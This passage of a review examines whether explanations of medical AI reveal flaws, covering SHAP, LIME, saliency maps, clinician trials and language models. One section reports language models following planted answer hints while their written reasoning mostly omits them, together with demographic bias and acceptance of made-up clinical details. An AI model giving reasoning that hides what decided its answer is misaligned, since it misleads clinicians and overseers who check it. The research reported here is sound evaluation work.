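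The remaining 0.01 is the interaction, meaning that asthma makes more difference to the prediction for older patients. Separate effects cannot show this, however carefully a program calculates them. Selbæk and Hammer point out that a readable additive model also loses this information. On the datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, the opaque models had an average AUC of 0.917, the predictions rebuilt from SHAP 0.895, and an additive model trained directly on the data 0.900. Someone who only wants a separate graph for each feature might as well use the additive model, because its graphs show exactly how it makes its predictions.

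### Do saliency maps depend on what the model learned?

LIME and SHAP at least have to use a model's predictions, but some saliency maps, which are meant to colour the parts of an image that influenced a network, depend very little on the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed this with two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

The first test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working backwards. This eventually erases everything the network learned, so a map that still looks the same cannot have shown what the network learned. The second test trains a network on images with shuffled labels, which it can memorise but which have no real connection to the images. If its maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the latter's maps do not explain how that network connects images with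 labels.

Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed when the researchers randomised the weights. Plain gradients, which show how sensitive the output is to each pixel, and GradCAM, which uses the network's last image layer, both passed. Integrated Gradients, a close relative of the Expected Gradients method that DeGrave and colleagues used on COVID-19 X-rays, had mixed results. After the researchers had randomised several layers, its maps of a bird still showed the bird's outline, although the pixels that counted for and against the prediction had changed.

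Some of the maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines the shapes in a picture without using any model. This helps explain why a worthless map can be convincing. A person sees the outline of a bird and assumes that the network based its prediction on the bird.

Passing the tests is only a minimum, since a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong things. It can also highlight the right place without explaining the prediction. Rudin shows two nearly identical maps of the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute".

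Numerical measures of an explanation's quality need checking too. When Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations, the damaged versions scored better than the originals on two established measures that reward simplicity.

### Can an explanation reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects?

Researchers can test explanations more directly by planting a fault in a model and checking whether the explanations reveal it. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so the model learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 12 students mentioned snow as a possible clue and 10 trusted the model. After seeing LIME's explanations, 25 mentioned snow and only 3 trusted the model.

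This was an easy test, because the snow was obvious and nearly half the students had already thought of it. *LIMEtree* also found a weakness in how LIME can test the effect of snow. If the program replaces a patch of snow with the patch's average colour, the off-white result still looks like snow.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) made the test harder in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by imagining an engineer who receives a network for reading X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag. To create such networks, they put a tag on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty and trained networks to estimate bone age. They also used stripes or a blurred background as the clue, and knee X-rays or dog photographs as the images. They called a network faulty if adding the clue to other images switched more than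 85% of its predictions to the category paired with that clue, and normal if the figure was below 10%.

They then scored how similar the maps were. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the scores for the tag on hand X-rays. An "ideal map" highlights only the tag.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
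|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's map of a tagged X-ray, and the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network's map of a tagged X-ray, and the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and normal networks' maps of an X-ray without a tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

An engineer who already suspected the tag could see it highlighted in the maps of tagged X-rays. But the maps also tended to highlight the tag when the network ignored it, so the engineer might reject a good network. Guided Backpropagation had the best score for finding the tag, but it had failed the 2018 tests and gave the strongest false alarms.

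The last row is for an engineer who has only X-rays without tags. The paper concludes that the maps would not reveal the problem. This is somewhat debatable, because for three of the four methods the two networks' maps were only weakly similar, so the fault did change them. But a real engineer has no normal network for comparison, and no map can point to a tag that isn't in the picture. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a common way to score all kinds of explanation when the clue is unknown, and concludes, more optimistically, that some of them may be effective.

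The blurred background was harder still to detect, and none of the maps showed it reliably even when the researchers knew about it. Concept activation, which measures how much a network depends on a concept the user chooses, detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. It gave fewer false alarms than the maps, but it can only find a flaw that the user thinks to test for.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate dog-breed models from 1 (definitely do not use) to 5 (definitely use). Among people who were not warned about possible shortcuts, the median rating of the faulty model was 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation tested. The explanations made these people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Among people who were warned, only those who saw concept activation rejected it, with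 a median rating of 2.

Doctors checking a model of patient records have an advantage over an engineer checking an image model. Asthma has its own column in the records, so SHAP or partial dependence can show how it affects the predictions even if nobody suspects a problem with it. A tag on an X-ray has no such column, and a blur doesn't even have a definite location in the image.

### What recent tests with planted faults found

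Most recent tests that report how often a method found a planted fault used everyday photographs or sound recordings. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a model trained on pictures of cats and cars, with a small white square in the top left corner of every car picture. On test images with the square, the brightest point of the map was on the square 96% of the time for a plain saliency map and 100% for GradCAM. On images without the square, the brightest point was still in that corner 56% of the time for the saliency map and 92% for GradCAM. A map can therefore sometimes reveal a shortcut even when the square is missing, probably because a network that relies on the square also has to detect its absence.

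In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), researchers added coughs to recordings so that a model would use them to recognise emotions. Their explanation method located the coughs with an AUC of 0.92. In the paper's example, the method also gave the cough some importance for a model trained on clean recordings.

*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) gives a much stronger reason to worry about false alarms. The researchers trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark. In the second, half the pictures of each animal had it, so it didn't help to tell them apart. In the third, none of the training pictures had it. The AUC of the networks trained under the first condition fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer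 indicated the animal, which shows that they had learned to use it as a shortcut.

Five popular methods, including Integrated Gradients, gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, however the network had been trained. They gave it even more importance in networks that had never seen a watermark. Whether the watermark had been a useful or useless clue in training explained only 2% to 3% of the variation in importance, while whether the picture contained a watermark explained between 61% and 70%.

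One cause seems to be the way these methods calculate importance. In Expected Gradients, for example, a pixel's importance score depends partly on how much the pixel differs from the comparison image, so a bright mark can score high even if the network is not very sensitive to it. When Clark and colleagues recoded the images so that dark pixels had high numbers, some of the methods gave the watermark less importance instead of more, although the pictures had not changed.

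If X-ray networks behave in the same way, a map that highlights a metal marker is weak evidence that the network uses the marker. DeGrave and colleagues had better evidence, because they swapped the markers between X-rays and saw the predictions change. *RoentMod* (2025) looks for shortcuts by using a program to make realistic changes to chest X-rays. It notes that saliency maps require experts to look through large sets of images by hand. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) summarises many maps at once to reduce that work, and it found planted shortcuts that appeared in only a small share of the pictures.

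The best recent figures for patient records come from Liu and Yang's test on models of stroke outcomes. A language model found nearly all the planted faults, and a simpler program found all of them. Neither result measures how often SHAP or LIME would find these faults.

Some older evidence supports LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on readable models of book and DVD reviews that used at most ten words for any one review, and it recovered more than 90% of the words the models used. These models were much simpler than the ones that need explaining. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides tests that include LIME, SHAP and small tabular models with known behaviour. But *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) warns that many tests of this kind decide which features should matter without checking that the model uses them. If an explanation then omits one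 of those features, either the explanation is wrong or the model never learned to use the feature. How often SHAP or LIME would find an unsuspected fault in a realistic medical model is still unknown.

### What happens when the methods disagree?

People who use explanations often try several methods on the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. One described a refused loan where a past bankruptcy made refusal more likely according to one explanation and less likely according to another.

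Krishna and colleagues measured how closely explanations agree by comparing a version of SHAP, LIME and four gradient methods. Their feature agreement measure is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, so two lists of five that share four features score 0.8. Stricter measures also require the shared features to have the same rank or the same sign in both explanations.

On a neural network that predicted COMPAS scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. On a model that sorted news stories by topic, most pairs agreed on the rank of fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. For photographs, agreement depended on how finely the methods divided the picture. LIME and SHAP worked with whole regions and shared 95% of the top ones, while the pixel rankings from Integrated Gradients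 and SmoothGrad had almost no correlation (0.001).

Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong, because the methods measure slightly different things. A gradient shows how a tiny change to a feature would affect the prediction, while SHAP compares the patient with a baseline. In the asthma example, different settings gave asthma a value of −2.5, −3 or −4, but all were negative, so a doctor would have had the same objection each time. The disagreement in the bankruptcy example is more serious, because nobody could tell from those explanations whether the model was treating bankruptcy sensibly.

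Agreement between explanations doesn't guarantee that they are right, either. Clark and colleagues' five methods all highlighted watermarks that the networks had never seen in training. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that different explanations of them agree more, but this agreement wouldn't prove the explanations correct. Developers can also deliberately make explanations hide what a model's predictions are based on.

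Krishna and colleagues asked another group of 25 people how they deal with disagreements between explanations. Of the 14 who had encountered such disagreements at work, 7 had personal rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method, and 5 did not know what to do. Only 2 suggested measuring how faithful the explanations were. The researchers also showed the group pairs of conflicting explanations. When people gave reasons for choosing one over the other, about a third of those reasons were that it better matched their intuition.

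Choosing explanations by whether they fit a doctor's intuition is risky. An explanation in which asthma lowers the risk of death goes against that intuition, and somebody who discarded it for that reason would miss the warning that the model is flawed. Intuition is also poor at catching false explanations. In 10 of their 40 cases, Tajgardoon and colleagues replaced the six strongest features in the explanation with the six weakest. The three doctors knew that some explanations were fabricated, but not which ones. A majority of them agreed with 78% of the features in the real explanations, but also with 52% of those in the fabricated ones.

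## Do doctors and other users notice the flaw when shown an explanation?

The Pittsburgh team found the asthma rule while checking a whole model that no hospital had used on patients. A doctor at the bedside instead sees one prediction about one patient, perhaps with an explanation, and has to decide quickly whether to follow the prediction. An explanation that helps a developer audit a model before release may not help a doctor judge a single prediction, though people who argue for explanations often treat these two uses as one. Most experiments with doctors have tested only the bedside use, and in those experiments explanations have rarely protected people from a model's mistakes.

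### Heat maps of a deliberately biased model

In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised experiment in JAMA with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at each patient's test results and chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

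The first two patients came without any AI advice. The next six came with a model's ratings for the three diseases. For three of these patients the ratings came from a standard model, and for the other three they came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Of the participants, 226 also saw a heat map of each X-ray, and the other 231 saw only the ratings. According to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave a high chance of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, rather than the lungs.

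| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No model | | 73% |
| Standard model | +2.9 | 76% |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 | 77% |
| Biased model | −11.3 | 62% |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 | 64% |

The heat maps did not undo the harm caused by the biased model. Clinicians who saw them did 2.3 points better with that model than clinicians who did not, but the difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even a gain of 7.2 points would have undone less than two-thirds of the harm.

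To recognize the flaw from a picture of highlighted bones, a clinician would have to notice that the lungs were not highlighted, guess that bones stood for age, and conclude that the model was ignoring the disease. The asthma graph was much easier to object to, because it named the feature and showed whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk. The participants also saw the biased model only three times, so they had little chance to notice a pattern. The experiment is strong evidence against relying on heat maps at the bedside, and weaker evidence about other explanations. It matters for policy because the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical software in the United States, asks developers in its guidance to make a model's logic transparent so that clinicians can review it.

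### Reading the formula and missing the mistake

A simple formula requires less guesswork than a heat map, but people can still overlook its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 members of the public to estimate New York apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the formula behind them, which used either two or eight features.

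The two-feature formula added $350,000 for every bathroom and $1,000 for every square foot. It ignored the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced a small apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula contained the information needed to spot this error, but in the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw a formula corrected the price less than those who saw only the prediction. People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, but this did not help them notice that the prediction was unreasonable.

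The same thing happened in a second experiment with lower prices, but not in a third, where people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. In the fourth, some people saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who didn't see the warning, those shown the formula were again worse at correcting the model. The warning largely removed this difference. The researchers think the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the apartment itself.

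The researchers invented the three-bathroom apartment because the formula showed them that the model overvalued bathrooms. They note that this weakness would have been harder to find in a black box. The formula therefore helped people looking for faults in the model as a whole but hindered people pricing one apartment at a time. Doctors might behave differently from people paid a dollar or two for an online task, but the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment were misled despite their expertise.

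### Do developers find the faults in an audit?

If readable models are most useful for audits, it matters how well people audit them. Kaur, Nori and colleagues, including Caruana, tested this in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) with 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Six participants used the graphs of a readable additive model, and five used SHAP charts of an opaque one. The models used data from the 1994 American census to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had built six problems into the task.

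| Problem | Participants who noticed it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the high earners had their age replaced with 38, the average | 4 |
| One kind of employer appeared under three different names | 1 |
| Two columns recorded the same facts about education | 3 |
| Working hours were grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Data from 1994 may not suit a model for use today | 10 |
| Explanations of 20 errors are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |

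Participants noticed 2.5 problems on average. This overstates how well they did, because direct questions about old data and the 20 errors gave them strong hints. The other four problems required them to see something wrong in the data or charts. They did so in only 11 of 44 chances, even though the researchers asked about the affected features by name and counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as a success.

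The false ages, which resemble the zeros that stood for unmeasured heart rates in the pneumonia records, made predicted income jump at exactly 38. One participant said of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the same faulty data, got the same answer as SHAP and was fully satisfied.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Some saw the real charts, while others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. The rearranged charts lowered people's confidence in the model, but did not significantly change how ready they thought it was for use. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds rated the model as ready to some degree. Fewer than 6% could accurately describe what the scores on any of the charts meant.

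Some of the results favour readable models. People read the additive model's graphs more accurately than the SHAP charts, and had less confidence in the model when its graphs were scrambled. People with more machine learning experience, or who read the charts more accurately, were also less willing to release the model.

Doctors and a developer did much better in the audit at the Münster hospital, where they found problems in 33 of 85 graphs. The doctors knew how their hospital treated patients and recorded data, and the team had agreed in advance what would count as a reason to object. Kaur's participants worked alone, and most knew little about the census data. But nobody had planted faults in the Münster model, so we can't tell how many the doctors missed. Neither study measured how often doctors who audit a model find a dangerous rule that is known to be there.

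### Why people miss what an explanation shows

One reason users miss flaws is that they trust the tool. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A doctor who has learned to trust a model may see little reason to study its explanation. Several of Kaur's participants trusted SHAP or the graphing software simply because it was popular and publicly available.

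Too much information is another cause. In the first two apartment experiments, people who saw the formula with eight features made the largest errors on ordinary apartments. Medical explanations can be far longer. *Ranking Rule-Based Automatic Explanations for Machine Learning Predictions on Asthma Hospital Encounters* (Zhang and Luo, 2021) describes a tool that explains why a model expects an asthma patient to need hospital care within a year. For patients whom the model correctly flagged and the tool could explain, it produced an average of over 5,000 rules each. At five seconds a rule, a doctor would need about seven hours to read them. Most of the rules partly repeat others, and usually only about a hundredth of the information is distinct, so Zhang and Luo wrote a program to rank the rules and show perhaps the top three.

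Ranking makes the list readable, but the list is still not a good safety check because the tool explains only high-risk predictions. In the test data, the model missed 65 of the 218 patients who went on to need hospital care for asthma, so a doctor would have seen no explanation for them. The model had wrongly rated these patients low risk, which is the same kind of error that threatened asthmatics with pneumonia.

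Lack of time makes these problems worse. *MDEF-AI*, a 2026 framework for evaluating medical AI, lists time pressure among the main causes of over-reliance and notes that people under heavy mental load depend more on a model's output. Reading an explanation adds to that load and takes time away from the patient's records, where a doctor might find better evidence that the prediction is wrong.

Finally, an explanation can sound plausible whatever the model does. Zhang and Luo's tool draws its rules from past patients' records, not from the model. Under one rule, a patient with at least 13 emergency visits and four steroid prescriptions in the past year will probably need hospital care. A doctor would agree, but the rule would read the same if the model had based its prediction on something absurd.

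Doctors may find false reassurance especially hard to detect. Tajgardoon and colleagues showed three doctors a mix of genuine and fabricated explanations for predictions about pneumonia patients. For patients who did badly, at least two of the three doctors agreed with 81% of the genuine features and only 27% of the fabricated ones. For patients who did well, the figures were 76% and 77%, so the doctors could not tell the difference, probably because almost any normal test result sounds like a good reason for a low risk. Only ten patients had fabricated explanations, five in each group, so the exact figures are uncertain. But a model that wrongly rates asthmatics as safe would also produce explanations that give reasons for a low risk, and doctors might not notice the error.

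### What recent trials found

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent review and covers research up to November 2025. It includes 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Most were small, with ten or fewer clinicians in 33 of them. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations protected clinicians against wrong advice. Two found that explanations did, two found that they made things worse, one had mixed results and one found no effect.

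In one of the two studies with bad results, the researchers deliberately included cases with a wrong classification, and clinicians followed the model in 86% of them. In the other, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately as the explanations became more detailed.

The larger studies in the review also give little reason to think that heat maps improve decisions. When 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans, a model's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it only to 88.5%, not a significant improvement. Only one of the review's most reliable studies was a real-time trial. In it, 45 emergency doctors received an accurate model's predictions with heat maps during their normal work and did not change their diagnoses.

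More recent experiments suggest that explanations often persuade people to follow advice without helping them tell correct advice from wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they overruled hardly changed, at 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them.

A citation can have a similar effect. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) studied 46 doctors who answered medical questions alone and then with a language model. Doctors whose first answer was wrong adopted the model's correct answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% of the time with one. But doctors whose first answer was right resisted a wrong answer from the model 92% of the time without a citation and only 35% of the time with one.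 Answers with citations may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not account for the whole change.

These figures show how average accuracy can hide the harm from bad advice. Suppose that in 100 cases the doctor is wrong and the model is right, and in 20 cases the doctor is right and the model is wrong. Without citations, the model would correct 34 mistakes and cause about 2. With citations, it would correct 77 and cause 13. Overall accuracy would improve a great deal, but the model would cause more than six times as many mistakes. If those 13 mistakes all affected one group, such as asthmatics, a trial that reported only average accuracy would not reveal it.

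### When explanations helped

The two imaging studies with good safety results tested methods designed to prevent over-reliance. One used "frictional" AI, which is meant to slow users down and make them think. It showed doctors examples for comparison, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. The other used "judicial" explanations, which put the cases for different answers side by side. The doctor then has to choose between them, whereas a single explanation mostly gives reasons to agree.

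The effect of explanations also depends on the user's experience. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites research in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly. But in the skin disease experiments that *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes, explanations made lay people more inclined to accept a machine's advice, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice. The users who benefit most from explanations may therefore also be the least able to recognise a bad one.

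In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026), eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 cases. Their average error was 1.14 units without help, 1.01 with the model's recommended dose, and 0.89 with the dose and an explanation. Adding the explanation did not significantly improve on the dose alone, and the clinicians had already seen the same cases, which may have helped. When the researchers secretly replaced the explanations with false ones in ten cases, the benefit shrank or turned into harm, especially for junior clinicians.

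He and colleagues had also adjusted their explanations to fit medical knowledge, for example by requiring a rise in blood sugar to count towards a higher dose. This made the explanations more convincing to experts but did not change the dosing model. If the model had wrongly learned to lower the dose when blood sugar rose, the original explanation might have revealed the fault, but the adjusted one would have hidden it. A similar constraint on an explanation of the Pittsburgh neural network could have removed asthma's protective effect from the doctor's screen while the network continued to rate asthmatics as safe. Constraining a readable model is different, because that changes the predictions too.

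Explanations do not always add to the benefit of AI advice. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, 121 people received a model's advice with one of three kinds of information: the features behind each prediction, similar examples, or only general facts about the model's performance. They detected far more infections than they did with a standard clinical rule. But explaining the individual predictions made no visible difference to their recall, which was 0.60 with the features, 0.62 with similar examples and 0.62 with only the general facts.

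Some of the more promising safeguards do not involve explaining the model. The apartment experiments support warning people about unusual cases, and perhaps asking for their own judgement first. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, from April 2026, found that warnings about possible errors reduced the influence of a biased AI in a simulated diagnosis task. A hospital could both ask doctors to record a diagnosis before they see the model's and flag patients unlike those in the training data. But neither measure would reliably have caught the asthma rule, because asthmatics were not unusual in the records and the model's low-risk rating would have looked like good news.

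## Can the reasoning of language models used in medicine be checked in the same way?

In October 2026 an app called Nolla Derm began issuing acne prescriptions in Utah without a doctor's visit. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, and within about 15 minutes the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. The price starts at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for 190 common drugs, but according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), a human doctor had to write the first prescription.

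Doctors supervise the app in three stages, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). Two physicians must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. The app then prescribes directly to up to 500 patients, and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the last stage, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes more frequent reviews in the later stages. According to the same article, the app can choose only from preapproved treatments and does not handle severe acne. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the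 Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from disclaiming liability for medical harm in its terms of service.

These reviews check the prescriptions but not how the app arrives at them. Suppose that in the last stage the app issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, and five of them are wrong because of a rare combination of symptoms. The app would agree with physicians 99.5% of the time, and a 10% sample would miss all five errors about 59% of the time.

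News reports don't say whether Nolla Derm uses a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. But many people already get medical advice from such models. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the most widespread medical use of these models is patients asking ChatGPT and similar systems about their health.

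A language model's input is text, which has no separate column for asthma. One patient's notes might list asthma by name, another's an inhaler, and another's only wheezing since childhood. Explanation methods that work on named features are therefore hard to apply. Researchers have tried reading the model's written reasoning, changing one detail of a case, and looking inside the network.

### Does the written reasoning mention what decided the answer?

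Language models can write out reasons for their answers, often called a chain of thought. A doctor who read "this patient has asthma, so the risk of death is lower" would object, even if they hadn't suspected a problem before. But reading the reasoning reveals such errors only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. To test that, researchers usually plant a clue that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

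Afolabi and colleagues did this with 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. They added a line telling the model that a particular option was correct, and in one version of the test that option was wrong.

| Model | Followed the wrong hint | Fall in accuracy | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
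| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |

The models predictably followed the hint, because a line that gives the correct answer is almost an instruction. It is more worrying that most of their explanations didn't mention it. A doctor reading those explanations would have seen medical reasons for an answer that the hint had decided. The researchers searched for particular phrases, so they may have missed subtle mentions.

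Studies that check only a model's final answer may miss influences that appear in its reasoning. Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 such models with hints such as a professor's opinion, and found that the reasoning mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time but the final answer only about 28.6% of the time. These figures are based on approximate keyword counts, and the test was not specifically medical, but the gap is large enough that anyone auditing a medical model should ask for its reasoning. Longer reasoning is not necessarily more faithful. One model with a typical reasoning length of 951 tokens, or pieces of words, was faithful in 84.9% of cases by the study's main measure, while the model with the longest reasoning, at 3,818 tokens, was faithful in 56.9%.

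Afolabi and colleagues also tested whether the models needed the facts they cited. They asked each model to quote the part of the question behind each step of its reasoning, then blanked out one quoted passage at a time in the question and asked it again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time. The researchers think many of the steps were probably written to justify an answer the model would have given anyway.

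Another possible reason is that several clues can support the same answer. One question describes a baby with repeated infections, pale skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, all of which point to the same rare disease. A model could use all four clues and still get the answer right without the silver hair. The researchers acknowledge that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the steps matter.

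A model can answer correctly even when its written reasoning is not faithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect how the model reached the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested several models on 150 medical exam questions and found that the reasoning behind correct answers was often less faithful than the reasoning behind wrong ones. This may be because a model can answer an easy question without relying on its written steps. The paper also warns that a model can give the same answer every time, or several models can agree, for different reasons. A hospital that asked three models for a second opinion could therefore be reassured by their agreement while learning little about their reasoning.

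*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that tests with hints are too harsh, because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. But an explanation that left out the asthma rule would not have protected anyone, even if the rest of it was accurate.

Reading the reasoning could therefore reveal an error that nobody had thought to look for, but only if the model sometimes writes it down. If a model mentioned a bad rule in only 5% of the cases where it used it, someone who read the reasoning in 60 of those cases would have about a 95% chance of seeing the rule at least once.

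### What happens when one detail of the patient changes?

Another approach compares the model's answers instead of examining its reasoning. Researchers submit the same case twice, changing one detail, such as the patient's income. If that detail is medically irrelevant, the advice should stay the same, so researchers can run this test without knowing the correct advice.

In a study published in Nature Medicine in April 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues ran this kind of check on nine language models. They gave the models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients described as having a high income, and advised no further testing more often for those with a low income. UCSF's *Study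 Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that the models were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. Prompts designed to reduce the bias did so in 67% of cases with GPT-4o, one of the nine models.

The size of the effect depended on the question. *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), a smaller, earlier version of the study, used 500 invented cases to test nine models' advice on urgency, testing, treatment and mental health. All nine gave significantly different advice about mental health for some groups, but only two did so about urgency, with differences of around 3%. GPT-4o was 73.3% more likely to recommend a mental health assessment if the patient was described as homeless than if no background was given.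 The models recommended these extra assessments for homeless patients with the same symptoms as everybody else, though a doctor might defend some of them.

GPT-5, a newer model, did no better. In *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), it recommended mental health screening for patients with several LGBTQIA+ labels in 100% of cases, whatever had brought them to hospital, compared with 41% to 73% for comparable groups with GPT-4o. The researchers also inserted one made-up medical detail into each case, and GPT-5 accepted or elaborated on it 65% of the time. Adding a single instruction cut this to 7.67%.

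Bias can also run in a direction people might not expect. In *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, Gandhi and Balas (2026) made GPT-5 choose 30,618 times which of two patients should get a scarce service, such as a quick appointment with a specialist. They told the model that both patients had the same need and would benefit equally. The table shows how often the model would choose a patient over one who differed only in the detail given. An unbiased model would do so 50% of the time.

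| Patient | Compared with | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | White | 80.7% |
| Black | White | 66.3% |
| Asian | White | 62.8% |
| Large public following | Unknown to the public | 33.9% |
| Major donor to the hospital | Not a donor | 32.0% |
| Friend of a hospital leader | No connection | 30.6% |
| High-status job | Hourly or service work | 30.5% |

The model favoured other patients over donors and prominent people, perhaps because of later training meant to prevent discrimination. It could have learned the opposite preference from human writing, since hospitals sometimes favour such people. The test probably exaggerates how much the model's preference would matter in practice, because even a slight preference can settle the choice between two medically equal patients, whereas in a real hospital one of them is usually sicker.

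The model also chose whichever patient came first 76.6% of the time. Gandhi and Balas found this because they had recorded the order of the patients and included it in their analysis. Afolabi and colleagues had looked for a similar effect in exam questions. They always put the correct answer second in the examples they showed the models, and found almost no effect. So finding little bias on one task is poor evidence that there will be little on another.

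Studies of medical images have found smaller differences. In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, GPT-5 diagnosed patients of different races about equally well from text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash together had four significant differences, but the study made 108 such comparisons, and about five would look significant by chance. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* analysed 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended slightly more invasive treatment for Black, Asian and Middle Eastern patients than for white patients. The effect was consistent but smaller than 0.02 points on the study's scale.

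This method could easily have confirmed the asthma rule, but somebody would first have had to think of testing asthma. A doctor would also have had to judge whether the result was right, because asthma should change the advice.

A program could test many details without anyone first suspecting that they matter. Liu and Yang's language model found planted faults this way, though only in models with named features. Free text allows far more combinations. Testing 1,000 details one at a time in 500 cases would take half a million queries, which is feasible, since Omar and colleagues collected more than three times as many answers. Testing every pair of those details in the same cases would take nearly 250 million queries.

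### Can researchers find the rule inside the network?

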